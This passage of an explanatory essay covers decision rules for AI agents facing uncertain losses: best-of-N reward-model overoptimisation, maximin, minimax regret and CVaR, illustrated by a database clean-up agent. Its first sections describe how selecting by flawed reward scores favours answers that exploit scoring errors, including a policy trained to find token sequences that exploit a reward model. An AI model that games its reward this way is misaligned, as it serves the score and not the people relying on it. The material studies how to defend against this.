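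Gui and colleagues examined 13 real reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the highest-scoring eighth of answers were worse than average, and all six involved writing code. With Starling-7B, apparently the same model that Kwa and colleagues tested, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave a correct program 16.5 percentage points less often than choosing one at random. Choosing by a reward model's scores can therefore be much worse than choosing at random, even if the scores look light-tailed.

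Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain how this can happen with normal distributions. Suppose right answers score higher than wrong ones on average, but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. Right answers usually win when N is small. As N grows, the highest score increasingly comes from the wrong answers, and the success rate eventually falls to zero. The crossover comes at roughly

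N = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, the crossover is near 7 answers. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.25, it is near 3,000. A team that tested 100 answers would see the problem only in the first case.

### When the error depends on the true value

The reassuring results for light tails assume that the error is independent of the true value, which is often false. In the clean-up example, suppose the true L is 20,000 but the agent's software still sets L to the records' storage cost of 40. One script saves 1 unit and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the records. Another saves 1.1 units by skipping a check, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying them.

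| Script | Score | True value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the check | 0.996 | −1 | 1.996 |
| Without the check | 1.06 | −18.9 | 19.96 |

The error is largest for the worse script because the software underestimates the harm of the outcome that makes that script bad. A search for higher scores will therefore move towards scripts that take more risks with the records, even without a heavy tail.

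An error that averages zero at every true value can also limit or reverse the gains from optimisation. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true value V is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the score contains a normal error only when V is between −1 and 1. Very high scores then come almost entirely from options in that range, so the expected true value never gets much above 1, however selective the system is. Gui and colleagues found that best-of-N could do worse than a random choice if normal errors were largest for the worst answers.

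Majka and El-Mhamdi report that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when the true value and the error are jointly normal. They assume, however, that the true value varies more than the error. In general, if V has variance a, X has variance b, and their covariance is c, the expected true value of an option with score s is

s × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c),

when both means are zero. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, this is −s/4, so every increase in the score lowers the expected true value. Light tails are therefore no protection against a large error that rises as the true value falls.

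In another of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, the error follows a power law, and large errors tend to occur when the true value is low. The true value falls towards its minimum of zero as the score rises, and, surprisingly, it falls faster when the error's tail is thinner. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the expected true value falls without limit. The error has the same mean and variance at every true value, but its tail is thickest where the true value is worst.

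### When the true value is heavy-tailed too

If both the true value and the error have power-law tails, a very high score usually comes from one of them being very large, most likely the one with the thicker tail. Suppose both have a minimum of 1, and the true value has a tail index of 2 and the error 3. The chance of exceeding 100 is then 1 in 10,000 for the true value and 1 in a million for the error, so about 99% of scores above 100 come from very valuable options. If the indices are swapped, about 99% come from large errors. If the indices are equal, about half do.

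This matters for systems that look for rare successes, such as the drug-screening agent in the previous section. If the benefits of drugs have a thicker tail than the errors in the tests, the company should pursue the molecules with the highest scores, because cutting off those scores would discard most of the value. Kwa and colleagues make a similar point about clipping the reward of a stock-trading agent, whose large gains and losses are real.

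### Other penalties and selection rules

KL divergence barely increases when a rare answer becomes vastly more probable, so one response is to use a penalty that is more sensitive to such changes. Rényi divergence has an adjustable order and approaches KL divergence as the order falls to 1. At order 2, it is the logarithm of the average of P/Q over the new policy's answers. KL divergence instead averages the logarithm of P/Q, which greatly reduces the influence of enormous ratios. For the power-law policies in the earlier table, the order-2 divergence rises from 11.5 to 18.4 to 25.3 as the KL divergence approaches zero.

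Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that limiting Rényi divergence also limits the average score for a family of heavy-tailed distributions. The family doesn't include power laws, but a standard inequality gives a limit for many of them. At order 2, a policy with divergence D from the base model can raise the average score by at most σ√(e^D − 1), where σ is the standard deviation of the base model's scores. This bound is finite if the tail index is above 2. Heavier tails need higher orders, such as an order above 11 for a tail index of 1.1.

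Zhang and colleagues also trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on rewards made heavy-tailed by raising the scores to high powers. They used a stronger reward model to measure true quality. As the language model moved away from its starting point, quality rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty, but usually rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties. They saw a similar contrast when they trained a policy to find token sequences that exploited a reward model with 8 billion parameters, whose scores were heavy-tailed without any artificial change.

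These experiments make Rényi penalties look promising, but the comparison isn't entirely even. All the runs used the same penalty weight, and Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL divergence, so the penalty in the Rényi runs was at least as strong. The mathematical guarantee also limits only the score and doesn't show that the true value will rise.

Another proposal, *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, March 2026), adapts the selection rule to each prompt. It generates a set of answers, estimates the shape of the upper end of their scores, and then chooses how strongly to favour the highest-scoring ones. It is more cautious when many scores crowd near a fixed maximum. The paper calls this a "heavy tail", which differs from the meaning used here. On mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with up to 1,024 answers generated for each, the method usually avoided the decline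 that affected best-of-N, and did better than a rule that was always cautious.

The shape of the scores may not be enough to identify the dangerous cases. When Gui and colleagues tried to predict where a limit on N would help, a measure of the spread of the top scores did worse than chance. A measure that used known right and wrong answers was highly accurate, and an ordinary measure of how often the reward model ranks a right answer above a wrong one did about as well. They could not test Best-of-Tails on the same data, and its estimate might do better.

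### Limiting the search and bounding the reward

When a search magnifies errors, caution means searching less intensively or limiting how much any one score can count. It doesn't necessarily mean choosing HOLD. Some systems also lower an option's score when several reward models rate it differently, which is a form of pessimism.

A bound on the reward has to apply to each answer. Kwa and colleagues show that applying a bounded function to the average score instead can make matters worse. Once the average is high enough, raising it further barely improves the objective, so the best remaining improvement is to reduce the KL divergence to nearly zero. A policy can do that and keep its high average by relying on a few answers with enormous scores. If no single answer can score more than 1,000, no policy can do this. But a bound doesn't correct a reward that undervalues a loss. Both clean-up scripts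 have scores close to 1, and the agent still picks the more dangerous one.

Limiting the search helps in that case too, though it is hard to know where to stop. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate in advance the point where optimisation becomes harmful, because that would require an exact description of what people want. They consider the strong form of Goodhart's law a plausible default for general-purpose AI and call for a principled limit on optimisation.

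That default seems too pessimistic for small searches on tasks with checkable answers. Most of the combinations that Gui and colleagues tested showed no decline with 32 answers, and the exceptions could be identified from labelled examples. In the six combinations with misleading top scores, using half of the data to choose a limit on N raised the success rate on the other half by an average of about 9 percentage points.

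The argument is stronger for rare disasters. A flaw that affects only the top 1 in 10,000 scores has almost no effect on a search of 32 options, so a test of that size can't reveal it. Gui and colleagues accordingly advise against assuming that results will keep improving when a search covers more options than the largest number tested. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the agent's scripts has a fault that destroys the records and raises the script's score above all the others. The agent has a 1 in 2,000 chance of running a faulty script if it picks the highest-scoring of five, and a 63% chance if it picks the highest-scoring of 10,000.

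## Worst-case and regret rules, and when to prefer them

An agent that limits its search still has to decide how to handle a loss it can't quantify. Suppose the company has investigated the value of its records and knows only that L lies between 1,000 and 15,000. ACT is then worth between 0.9 and −0.5, while HOLD is worth 0, so the range doesn't determine which is better.

The agent could treat every value in the range as equally likely and use the average, 8,000, which favours ACT. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls this kind of assumption "essentially arbitrary", because people who know nothing about the probabilities have no reason to think they are equal. The decision can also depend on how the agent applies equal weights. If the range ran up to 30,000, equal weight on every value would give a mean of 15,500 and favour HOLD, while equal weight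 on every doubling of L would give a mean of about 8,500 and favour ACT. Worst-case and regret rules use only the range, so the agent does not have to choose how to weight the values within it.

### Three rules

Maximin over outcomes, which the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in the 1940s, ranks each option by its worst possible outcome. At worst, ACT saves 1 unit and destroys records worth 15,000, a total of −14,999. HOLD can't do worse than 0, so the rule picks HOLD. It would still pick HOLD if the clean-up failed once in a trillion runs, or if the records were worth only 2 units, because it ignores probabilities and ACT's worst case would still be below 0. Heal and Millner (2014) point out in *Uncertainty and Decision Making in Climate Change Economics* that rules that need no probabilities are helpful when nobody has any, but otherwise ignore useful information. Here they would ignore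 the probability of the disaster, which the clean-up agent knows.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a less wasteful rule, maxmin expected utility, in 1989. The agent starts with a set of probability distributions that fit the evidence, calculates each option's expected utility under each one, and picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) applies the rule to six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. The rule picks a bet that pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands, even though that bet is not the best of the six at any single probability. A bet that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails pays more on average if the chance of heads is above 35%, but only 2.28 on average if the chance is 28%.

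In the clean-up, the agent knows the probability but not the value, so it takes the worst case over L instead. In *Persuading Risk-Conscious Agents*, Anunrojwong, Iyer and Lingenbrink (2022) define a rule of this form, which uses the lowest expected utility over an unknown parameter of the utility function. They distinguish it from Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, which uses the lowest expected utility over a set of probabilities. The arithmetic is the same here because the probability and L are multiplied together. Under maximin over values, ACT scores −0.5 and HOLD scores 0, so the agent picks HOLD.

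Leonard Savage introduced minimax regret in 1951. An option's regret is how far it falls short of the best option in the same circumstances. If L is 15,000, HOLD is best and ACT has a regret of 0.5. If L is 1,000, ACT is best and HOLD has a regret of 0.9. The rule is to choose the option with the smaller maximum regret, which is ACT.

| Rule | ACT | HOLD | Choice | Upper bound on L above which the rule picks HOLD |
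|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin over outcomes | Worst outcome −14,999 | Worst outcome 0 | HOLD | 1 |
| Maximin over values | Worst expected utility −0.5 | Worst expected utility 0 | HOLD | 10,000 |
| Minimax regret | Largest regret 0.5 | Largest regret 0.9 | ACT | 19,000 |

The 19,000 figure assumes that the lower bound stays at 1,000. In a choice between ACT and HOLD, minimax regret gives the same answer as setting L to the midpoint of its range, which is 8,000 here. When the range is very wide, the midpoint is about half the upper bound. If L could be anything from 10 to 1 million, the midpoint would be about 500,000 and the rule would pick HOLD.

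Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, explain why planners often prefer regret to a plain worst-case rule. Britain's National Grid uses regret every year to decide which reinforcements to its network to start. Suppose running the clean-up (ACT) saves 1 unit compared with not running it (HOLD), except in a flood. A flood would cost the company 100,000 units anyway, and 0.01 more if the agent had just run the clean-up. A worst-case rule compares the options only in the flood, so it picks HOLD to save 0.01 and gives up the 1 unit that ACT saves in every other case. Minimax regret picks ACT, because ACT is at most 0.01 worse than HOLD, while HOLD can be 1 unit worse than ACT.

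Anderson and Zachary also compared the rules on random problems with three options, two equally likely scenarios, and costs between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under the worst-case rule and 0.329 under minimax regret. Minimising expected cost gives the lowest possible average, 0.325. Minimax regret was therefore only slightly worse than the best rule in these problems, although none of them had the lopsided stakes of the clean-up.

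### A classifier for several cost matrices

A worst-case rule can also guide training. Wang and Tang (2012), in *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs*, consider a yes-or-no classifier that has to work under several cost matrices, perhaps because experts disagree or because conditions vary from place to place. They look for the minimax classifier, whose highest total cost under any of the matrices is as low as possible. Their algorithm has four steps:

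1. Delete every matrix that another one dominates, meaning that the other's costs for both kinds of error are at least as high.
2. For each remaining matrix, train a classifier that minimises the total cost under that matrix alone.
3. For each pair of matrices, train a classifier that minimises the larger of its two total costs.
4. From all these classifiers, choose the one whose highest cost under any matrix is lowest.

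Pairs are enough because of how total cost changes as a classifier goes from missing many cases to raising many false alarms. Under any one matrix, the cost falls to a low point and then rises, provided that the best available trade-offs between the two errors form a convex curve. With several matrices, the highest cost across them is smallest either at the low point of one matrix's cost curve or where a falling curve crosses a rising one. One of the classifiers trained for a single matrix or a pair will therefore minimize the worst-case cost, if training finds the true optimum. For 20 matrices, that requires solving at most 210 training problems.

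Wang and Tang tested the algorithm on ten data sets with 3 to 20 random cost matrices. On a mushroom data set with 20 matrices, the algorithm's worst-case cost on new data was 2,040, compared with 4,269 for the best classifier trained on a single matrix. The gap was smaller on a fraud-detection set, where the costs were 451 and 506. Training directly on all 20 matrices did worse than both methods on both sets. In theory, direct training should do at least as well as the algorithm, so this result probably reflects the paper's simple learning method. All the costs in the matrices were between 0 and 10, so the tests are weak evidence about rare disasters.

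The algorithm needs only its first step if only the cost of a miss is uncertain. With the cost of a false alarm fixed at 1, the matrix with the highest miss cost dominates the others, and the algorithm trains for that matrix alone. For the clean-up, L is set to 15,000, which is again maximin over values. Pairs matter only when one expert sets a higher cost for misses and another sets a higher cost for false alarms.

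The matrices also need a common scale, just as utilities do when an agent averages over several people's values. Otherwise, the expert who uses the largest numbers can determine the worst case. Wang and Tang therefore object to an earlier method that rescaled every matrix so that one kind of error had a cost of 1.

### Rawls's conditions for planning for the worst

The best-known account of when to use maximin comes from political philosophy. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, asks which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know what place they would have in it. Rawls thinks that maximin is generally a poor guide to choice under uncertainty, but defends it in situations with three features, which Rawls credits to William Fellner:

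- The chooser has no reliable probabilities.
- The chooser cares very little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

Rawls adds that the case for the rule is strongest when all three features are present to a high degree.

The clean-up meets these conditions only in part. The agent knows the chance of disaster but not how likely each value of L is, so the lack of probabilities supports applying maximin to the possible values of L, not to outcomes. Repetition mostly evens out luck in individual runs, since a million independent clean-ups will probably produce close to 100 disasters. But it doesn't correct a mistake about L. If L is really 15,000, the agent loses 0.5 units per run on average.

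Whether the company has little to gain depends on how many runs it considers. Saving 1 unit once may be unimportant, but choosing HOLD for each of 10,000 databases gives up 10,000 units. A company with assets of 1 million could accept a loss of 15,000, though it might not if the records were patients' medical histories.

Stephen Gardiner turned Rawls's conditions into a principle for environmental policy in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). Sunstein recounts Gardiner's example of a choice between two options with unknown probabilities. The first brings either $100 or a bullet, and the second either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people would take the second, since an extra $50 matters so little compared with being shot. Gardiner requires the threats to be "realistic", to stop people from inventing worse and worse cases. Sunstein finds this puzzling, because dismissing a threat as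 unrealistic is already a judgement about its probability.

A common complaint is that the principle is trivial, because people should obviously protect themselves when they give up almost nothing by doing so. Disputes arise when protection requires large sacrifices, and Sunstein doubts that governments could care very little about what they would give up to eliminate the worst cases of climate change or artificial intelligence. Gardiner applied the principle to genetically modified crops, and the philosopher Jon Elster used a similar argument against nuclear power. Sunstein thinks both examples now look badly out of date, which suggests that people can easily underestimate the benefits they are giving up.

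*There is no core to precaution* (2009) makes a more basic objection. It disputes Gardiner's claim that the principle captures people's intuitions about the central environmental cases, and argues that several different practices from navigation capture them better.

Sunstein adapts Rawls's conditions by asking how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and how much would be lost by avoiding it. A regulator may be able to answer both questions without probabilities. Suppose a new technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. Maximin would require a ban, but Sunstein would consider allowing the technology if $10 million isn't a serious loss. Minimax regret also favors allowing it, since a ban could forgo $2 billion while permission could lose only $10 million.

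### A defensible bound and a search for the worst case

Learning systems need two further conditions, one of which is a defensible upper bound on the loss L. Without that bound, maximin over values chooses HOLD however small the chance of disaster is. If HOLD also carries some risk, both options have a worst case of minus infinity and the rule can't rank them.

The company can sometimes create a bound on the loss. If it keeps paper originals and can rebuild any destroyed records for at most 8,000 units, ACT is worth at least 0.2, so even maximin over values selects it. The company's total assets of 1 million would also be a defensible bound, but that is so far above the break-even loss that the rule would select HOLD.

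The other condition is that something is looking for the worst case. Rawls observes that maximin selects the principles people would want if their enemies assigned their places in society, though he doesn't assume that such enemies exist. Troffaes similarly describes maxmin expected utility as the best strategy against an opponent who chooses the least favourable distribution.

An attacker may be such an opponent, though nature rarely is. Suppose 1 in 10,000 databases has a fault that makes the clean-up destroy its records. If jobs arrive at random, the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000. If an attacker knows where the faults are and can choose the jobs, the chance is close to 1, and an expected-cost calculation that uses 1 in 10,000 is wrong. An optimiser can have a similar effect without hostile intent. In the earlier example of a search through 10,000 scripts, picking the highest-scoring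 one raised the chance of running a faulty script from 1 in 10,000 to 63%.

A worst-case rule is safe against an attacker only if the attacker can't change the admissible set. If the agent added every reported threat to the set, anyone could stop it by sending a message that warns of a loss of 10^30 units. A designer who expects attacks can therefore let the attacker choose any case within the bound, but someone else has to set the bound.

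### Harsanyi's objection

From the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s, maximin and related rules were the prevailing way to make decisions when probabilities were unknown, according to *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (Harsanyi, 1975). Harsanyi, an economist, thought this had been a mistake. Suppose you live in New York and can have either a tedious, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago that you would have to fly to. Under maximin, you would stay in New York because the plane might crash, however good the Chicago job and however safe the plane, and by the same reasoning you could never cross a street.

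Harsanyi objects that maximin makes a decision depend entirely on an unlikely event, however unlikely it is. Someone who follows the rule acts as if the worst case had a probability of one, or nearly one. Rawls acknowledges a similar difficulty. Suppose one option yields 0 or n, and another yields 1/n or 1. Maximin always selects the second, even when n is a billion and the choice risks giving up a billion to secure a billionth. Rawls answers that such extreme trade-offs can't arise between the members of a just society. Software agents can face them, for example when a clean-up has a one in a trillion chance of causing harm.

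This objection seems decisive against maximin over outcomes whenever the agent has a rough idea of the probabilities. It is much weaker against rules that use the worst expected utility. If the chance of a crash is known to be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a million, maxmin expected utility uses 1 in a million, and a good enough job in Chicago is still the better choice. Likewise, if the clean-up failed once in a trillion runs, maximin over values would choose ACT for any range of L below a trillion.

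Harsanyi makes the broader claim that maximin gives reasonable advice only where expected utility gives nearly the same advice. To see what this involves in the clean-up, suppose L is either 1,000 or a higher value. The table shows how probable the higher value must be before an agent that maximises expected utility chooses HOLD.

| Higher value of L | Probability needed for HOLD |
|---|---|
| 15,000 | Above 64% |
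| 150,000 | Above 6% |
| 1.5 million | Above 0.6% |

When the higher value is 15,000, maximin over values agrees with expected utility only for someone fairly pessimistic, but when it is 1.5 million, they agree for anyone who gives the higher value more than a negligible probability. Maximin is still useful in the second case because a committee whose members disagree about the distribution can settle on HOLD without first agreeing on a number, although Harsanyi would conclude that the rule is unnecessary there.

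Sunstein's earlier essay *Maximin* offers Harsanyi some support. It calls the maximin rule generally a bad idea for regulation but lists four conditions that make it attractive. Under two of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis might recommend eliminating the worst outcome anyway. A third is a heavy-tailed distribution of losses. The essay also warns that regulation can prevent unlikely but enormous benefits, which it calls "miracles".

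The fourth condition is that nobody can assign probabilities at all, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. Harsanyi denies that a rational person can be in this position, because any choice reveals something about the person's probabilities. Suppose a person is offered either $100 if a candidate wins an election or $100 if the candidate loses. Taking the first bet implies that the person gives the candidate at least an even chance of winning, and taking the second implies at most an even chance.

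Sunstein replies that choices can reveal probabilities without giving anyone a good reason to rely on them. An observer could infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but the dogs may still have no idea what the real risks are. He concedes that complete ignorance is rare in regulation, and that officials can usually give at least a range.

An agent facing Harsanyi's bets might put the candidate's chance of winning between 30% and 70%. If it uses maxmin expected utility, it values each bet at $30 and would rather have a certain $40 than either bet. No single probability can explain this preference, because any probability makes at least one of the bets worth $50 or more. Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiments in 1961 drew attention to this dislike of unknown probabilities, which many people share. Heal and Millner think reasonable people can disagree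 about it.

Risk-weighted expected utility gives extra weight to bad outcomes without ignoring the others. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, recommends it in place of the strong precautionary principle. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that aversion to risk justifies the precautionary principle better than aversion to unknown probabilities does. If so, designers who fear a disaster should say how much extra weight it deserves, even when they know its probability exactly.

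### Where the set ends

Worst-case rules replace the difficulty of assigning probabilities with the difficulty of setting a range. If the company can't justify a probability for L = 15,000, it may also struggle to explain why the range stops there and not at 9,000 or 25,000. The choice of upper bound matters because maximin over values chooses ACT if the bound is 9,900 and HOLD if it is 10,100.

Minimax regret has the same weakness. For example, suppose the company has 14 databases with the same unknown L, and the agent has to decide how many to clean. If it cleans nine and L is 15,000, its regret is 9 × 0.5 = 4.5. If it cleans nine and L is 1,000, its regret from the five it left alone is 5 × 0.9 = 4.5. Any other number has a larger maximum regret, so under minimax regret the agent cleans nine.

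Adding a hundred more values between 1,000 and 15,000 would leave the answer at nine, because it depends only on the two ends. Raising the upper end to 25,000 would lower the answer to five. Anderson and Zachary prove more generally that when a planner chooses n continuous quantities, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the answer, under certain convexity conditions. A planner who prepares 50 scenarios for a decision about one quantity may therefore be relying on only two of them. Anderson and Zachary conclude that minimax rules often replace arbitrary probabilities with a similarly arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

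They propose building the analysis around core scenarios and requiring each extreme scenario to be no more likely than the core scenario it belongs to. Suppose the company considers losses of 1,000, 4,000 and 15,000, and is confident that 15,000 is no more likely than 4,000. The highest possible mean is then 9,500, which occurs when 4,000 and 15,000 each have a probability of one half. ACT is worth at least 0.05 under every remaining distribution, so a worst-case rule chooses it. People may find it easier to compare the likelihoods of two scenarios than to specify a full distribution. Like CVaR, which averages over a chosen worst fraction of cases, this approach lies between using the average and using the worst case.

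The company can also shrink the set by asking the data owner more questions. Some systems choose the question that would most reduce their largest possible regret. But questions about what people want may not reveal the upper bound if nobody has had to think about such a loss.

### How the menu of options affects regret

Regret depends on what else the agent could have done, so adding an option can change which of the existing options the agent chooses. Suppose a vendor offers to lock the database and archive its records. Accepting would rule out the clean-up, and the archive is worth more when the records are more valuable.

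| Option | Value if L is 1,000 | Value if L is 15,000 | Largest regret without the archive | Largest regret with the archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| HOLD | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Archive | −1 | 0.6 | Not available | 1.9 |

Adding the archive as a third option changes the minimax-regret choice from ACT to HOLD. The archive has the highest maximum regret of the three, but it improves the best available outcome when L is high, which increases ACT's regret in that case.

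Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is strictly the best in at least one scenario, adding a suitable dummy option will make it the minimax-regret choice. A contractor competing for a project could exploit this by submitting an extra proposal that nobody will accept. Minimax regret can also produce cycles when options are compared in pairs, ranking y above x, z above y, and x above z.

Grouping decisions can also change what the rule recommends. The agent that considered 14 databases together cleaned nine, but if it took them one at a time, it would choose ACT every time and clean all 14. In a similar example from Anderson and Zachary, the rule approves two identical projects if they are assessed separately but only one if they are assessed together.

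Defenders of regret can reply that how well a person chose depends partly on what else they could have done. Anderson and Zachary describe axioms by Jörg Stoye that lead to minimax regret and allow the choice to depend to some extent on which options are available. Under these axioms, a new option that is never better than the best existing one can't change the choice unless the agent selects it. The archive would be the best option if L were 15,000, so the axioms allow it to change the choice even if the agent doesn't select it.

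A planner can reduce the problem by fixing the list of options before anyone sees the scenarios, or by measuring regret against the median option instead of the best. Anderson and Zachary find the median version harder to manipulate with extreme dummy options, although the archive would still change the choice to HOLD in this example. No regret rule removes the problem entirely without bringing unknown probabilities into the calculation. Anderson and Zachary prove that, with at least three options, a continuous rule based on ordinary regret avoids the problem only if it is equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. Maximin doesn't have this weakness, because adding an option doesn't change the worst case of the others.

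### Changes of mind

An agent using maximin over values can make a plan and then abandon it without learning anything about L. Suppose there is an even chance that a buyer will take over the database next week at a price worth L/10,000 units. If the sale falls through, the agent has to choose between ACT and HOLD. Whether the sale succeeds does not depend on L.

| Plan if the sale falls through | Expected value if L is 1,000 | Expected value if L is 15,000 | Worst case |
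|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| HOLD | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

The best plan is ACT, because a high L would make the clean-up worse but the sale more profitable. Once the sale has fallen through, the worst case is −0.5 for ACT and 0 for HOLD, so the agent switches to HOLD. It has learned nothing new about L, but the possible sale no longer offsets the possible loss. An agent that maximised expected utility with a fixed distribution over L would never reverse its plan this way. Troffaes notes that Teddy Seidenfeld has argued against maxmin expected utility because of how it behaves in sequential decisions.

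One answer is to bind the agent to its original plan. This raises the guaranteed expected value from 0.05 to 0.5, so a way to do this is worth up to 0.45 units to the company. Binding is risky if the plan overlooked something important, and an operator may want to keep the power to intervene. Alternatively, the agent can predict that it will choose HOLD later and take this into account when evaluating the plan. That makes its behaviour consistent but gives up the 0.45-unit gain from binding.

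A change of plan can be reasonable when it follows from new evidence. Heal and Millner describe a study by Woodward and Bishop that applied maximin to climate policy, with a chance to learn and revise the policy in 2085. The best plan was to act as if the catastrophic scenario were true and change course later if new evidence showed that the milder one was correct. Starting cautiously makes more sense if the damage is irreversible.

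Minimax regret avoids the reversal in the sale example because the sale adds the same amount to both plans, which leaves their regrets in the same order. But its choice can reverse when the available options change. An agent that plans HOLD while the archive is on offer will switch to ACT if the vendor withdraws the offer, even though the agent never intended to accept it.

### Choosing a rule

These arguments favour different rules in different circumstances. If two rows of the table apply, the company has to decide which problem worries it more.

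| Condition | Rule favoured | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every value in the range leads to the same choice | Expected utility with any value in the range | The remaining uncertainty can't change the decision |
| People can defend a distribution over L | Expected utility | It uses all the information and keeps plans consistent |
| People know only a range, and acting wrongly and holding back wrongly could cost similar amounts | Minimax regret, with a fixed menu | It counts the gains that caution gives up |
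| People know only a range with a defensible upper bound, there is little to gain, and the worst loss is unacceptable | Maximin over values | Caution costs little, and expected utility would usually agree |
| An attacker or a powerful search selects cases within a known bound | Maximin over values, or over outcomes if the attacker controls what happens | The worst case is no longer unlikely |
| Interested parties can add options to the menu | Maximin over values in preference to minimax regret | A dummy option can't change the choice between existing options |
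| The agent faces a series of linked decisions | Expected utility, or a worst-case plan that binds the agent | Worst-case rules can reverse their own plans |
| People can say which values are more likely, but not by how much | A rule between the average and the worst case | The full range ignores what people know |
| Nobody can defend an upper bound on L | None of the three rules by itself; look first for a way to limit the loss, such as a backup | The bound would determine the answer |

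## Rules between the average and the worst case

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average result in the worst x% of cases, for a chosen x. When x is 100, it is the ordinary average, and as x shrinks towards zero, it approaches the worst case. The clean-up agent can apply CVaR either to the possible outcomes of a run or to the possible values of L, and the two uses give different answers.

### CVaR over outcomes

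Suppose the agent judges each option by the worst 5% of its outcomes. For ACT, that 5% contains every disaster, plus 499 ordinary runs for each disaster. ACT is then worth

1 − L/500.

The disaster counts 20 times as much as it does in the average, so the break-even loss falls from 10,000 to 500. The agent still needs to know whether L is above 500. If the chosen fraction is 1 in 10,000 or smaller, it contains only disasters, and the rule becomes maximin over outcomes.

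*Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. If the chance of getting less than the best possible result is smaller than the chosen fraction, CVaR rises and falls linearly with the mean. Both rules therefore rank two clean-up scripts in the same order if each saves 1 unit when nothing goes wrong. The rules can disagree about ACT and HOLD only because a normal run of ACT is worth more than HOLD.

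L already includes the company's aversion to risk, so applying CVaR to outcomes may count that aversion twice. The result also depends on how the agent groups its decisions. Over a programme of 10,000 independent clean-ups, the worst 5% of programmes have about 3.5 disasters on average, compared with one in a typical programme. The break-even loss is therefore about 2,900 when the whole programme is judged together, compared with 500 when each run is judged separately. An agent with an L of 2,000 would reject every clean-up individually but accept all 10,000 as a group.

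### CVaR over the unknown loss

The agent can instead leave the 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster unchanged and apply CVaR to its uncertainty about L, replacing the mean of L with the average of the worst 5% of possible values. The table shows this calculation for a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1,000.

| Tail index | Mean of L | Average of the worst 5% of values | Choice using the mean | Choice using CVaR |
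|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 8,900 | ACT | ACT |
| 1.5 | 3,000 | 22,100 | ACT | HOLD |
| 1.2 | 6,000 | 72,800 | ACT | HOLD |
| 1.1 | 11,000 | 167,500 | HOLD | HOLD |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | HOLD | HOLD |

With a tail index of 1.5, the value of ACT falls from 0.7 under the mean to −1.2 under CVaR, which here averages only the worst 5% of outcomes. Any fraction below about 16% would lead to HOLD, so the choice of fraction may determine the decision. CVaR also needs more data than the mean, since a company with 100 loss figures has only five in the worst 5%. It doesn't help when the mean is infinite, because the average of the worst 5% is then infinite too.

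A programmer has to specify which tail the software uses. If the software treats L as one more random feature of each run, the worst 5% of runs includes every disaster, regardless of size, so only the mean of L matters. With an index of 1.5, ACT is then worth 1 − 3,000/500 = −5.

Some methods mix CVaR with the average. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (Liang and Yu, 2026) uses a weighted sum of the two to steer an image generator without retraining it, and reports better results in the tail with a competitive average cost. In the clean-up, giving 10% of the weight to the worst 5% of outcomes and 90% to the average would set the break-even loss at about 3,400.

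### CVaR as a worst case over probabilities

CVaR can also be described as a worst case over probability distributions. CVaR at 5% equals the lowest expected value among all distributions that make no outcome more than 20 times as likely as the agent thinks it is. For the clean-up, the worst such distribution raises the chance of disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500, which again makes ACT worth 1 − L/500.

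This kind of equivalence, known as duality, holds for all the rules called coherent risk measures. These satisfy a few axioms, one of which is that the risk of two gambles combined is never more than the sum of their separate risks. Each measure equals the worst-case expected loss over some set of distributions, so using it amounts to using maxmin expected utility with that set. For CVaR over L, the set contains every distribution that gives no value of L more than 20 times its original weight.

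Duality also means that the agent's choices don't reveal the reason for its caution. One designer may trust the figure of 1 in 10,000 but dislike risk, while another is indifferent to risk but suspects the true chance could be 20 times as high. Both could use CVaR at 5%. The second designer, more than the first, should also run more tests, because good results would justify a smaller set of distributions.

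### Charging the adversary by KL divergence

A limit of 20 times is abrupt. A smoother approach lets the adversary choose any distribution, but charges for moving away from what the agent believes. Let r be the value of an option, p the agent's distribution over r, and Q the adversary's. The adversary makes

E_Q[r] + β × KL(Q, p)

as small as possible, where E_Q is the average under Q and KL(Q, p) is the KL divergence of Q from p. A large β makes the adversary expensive and the agent less cautious.

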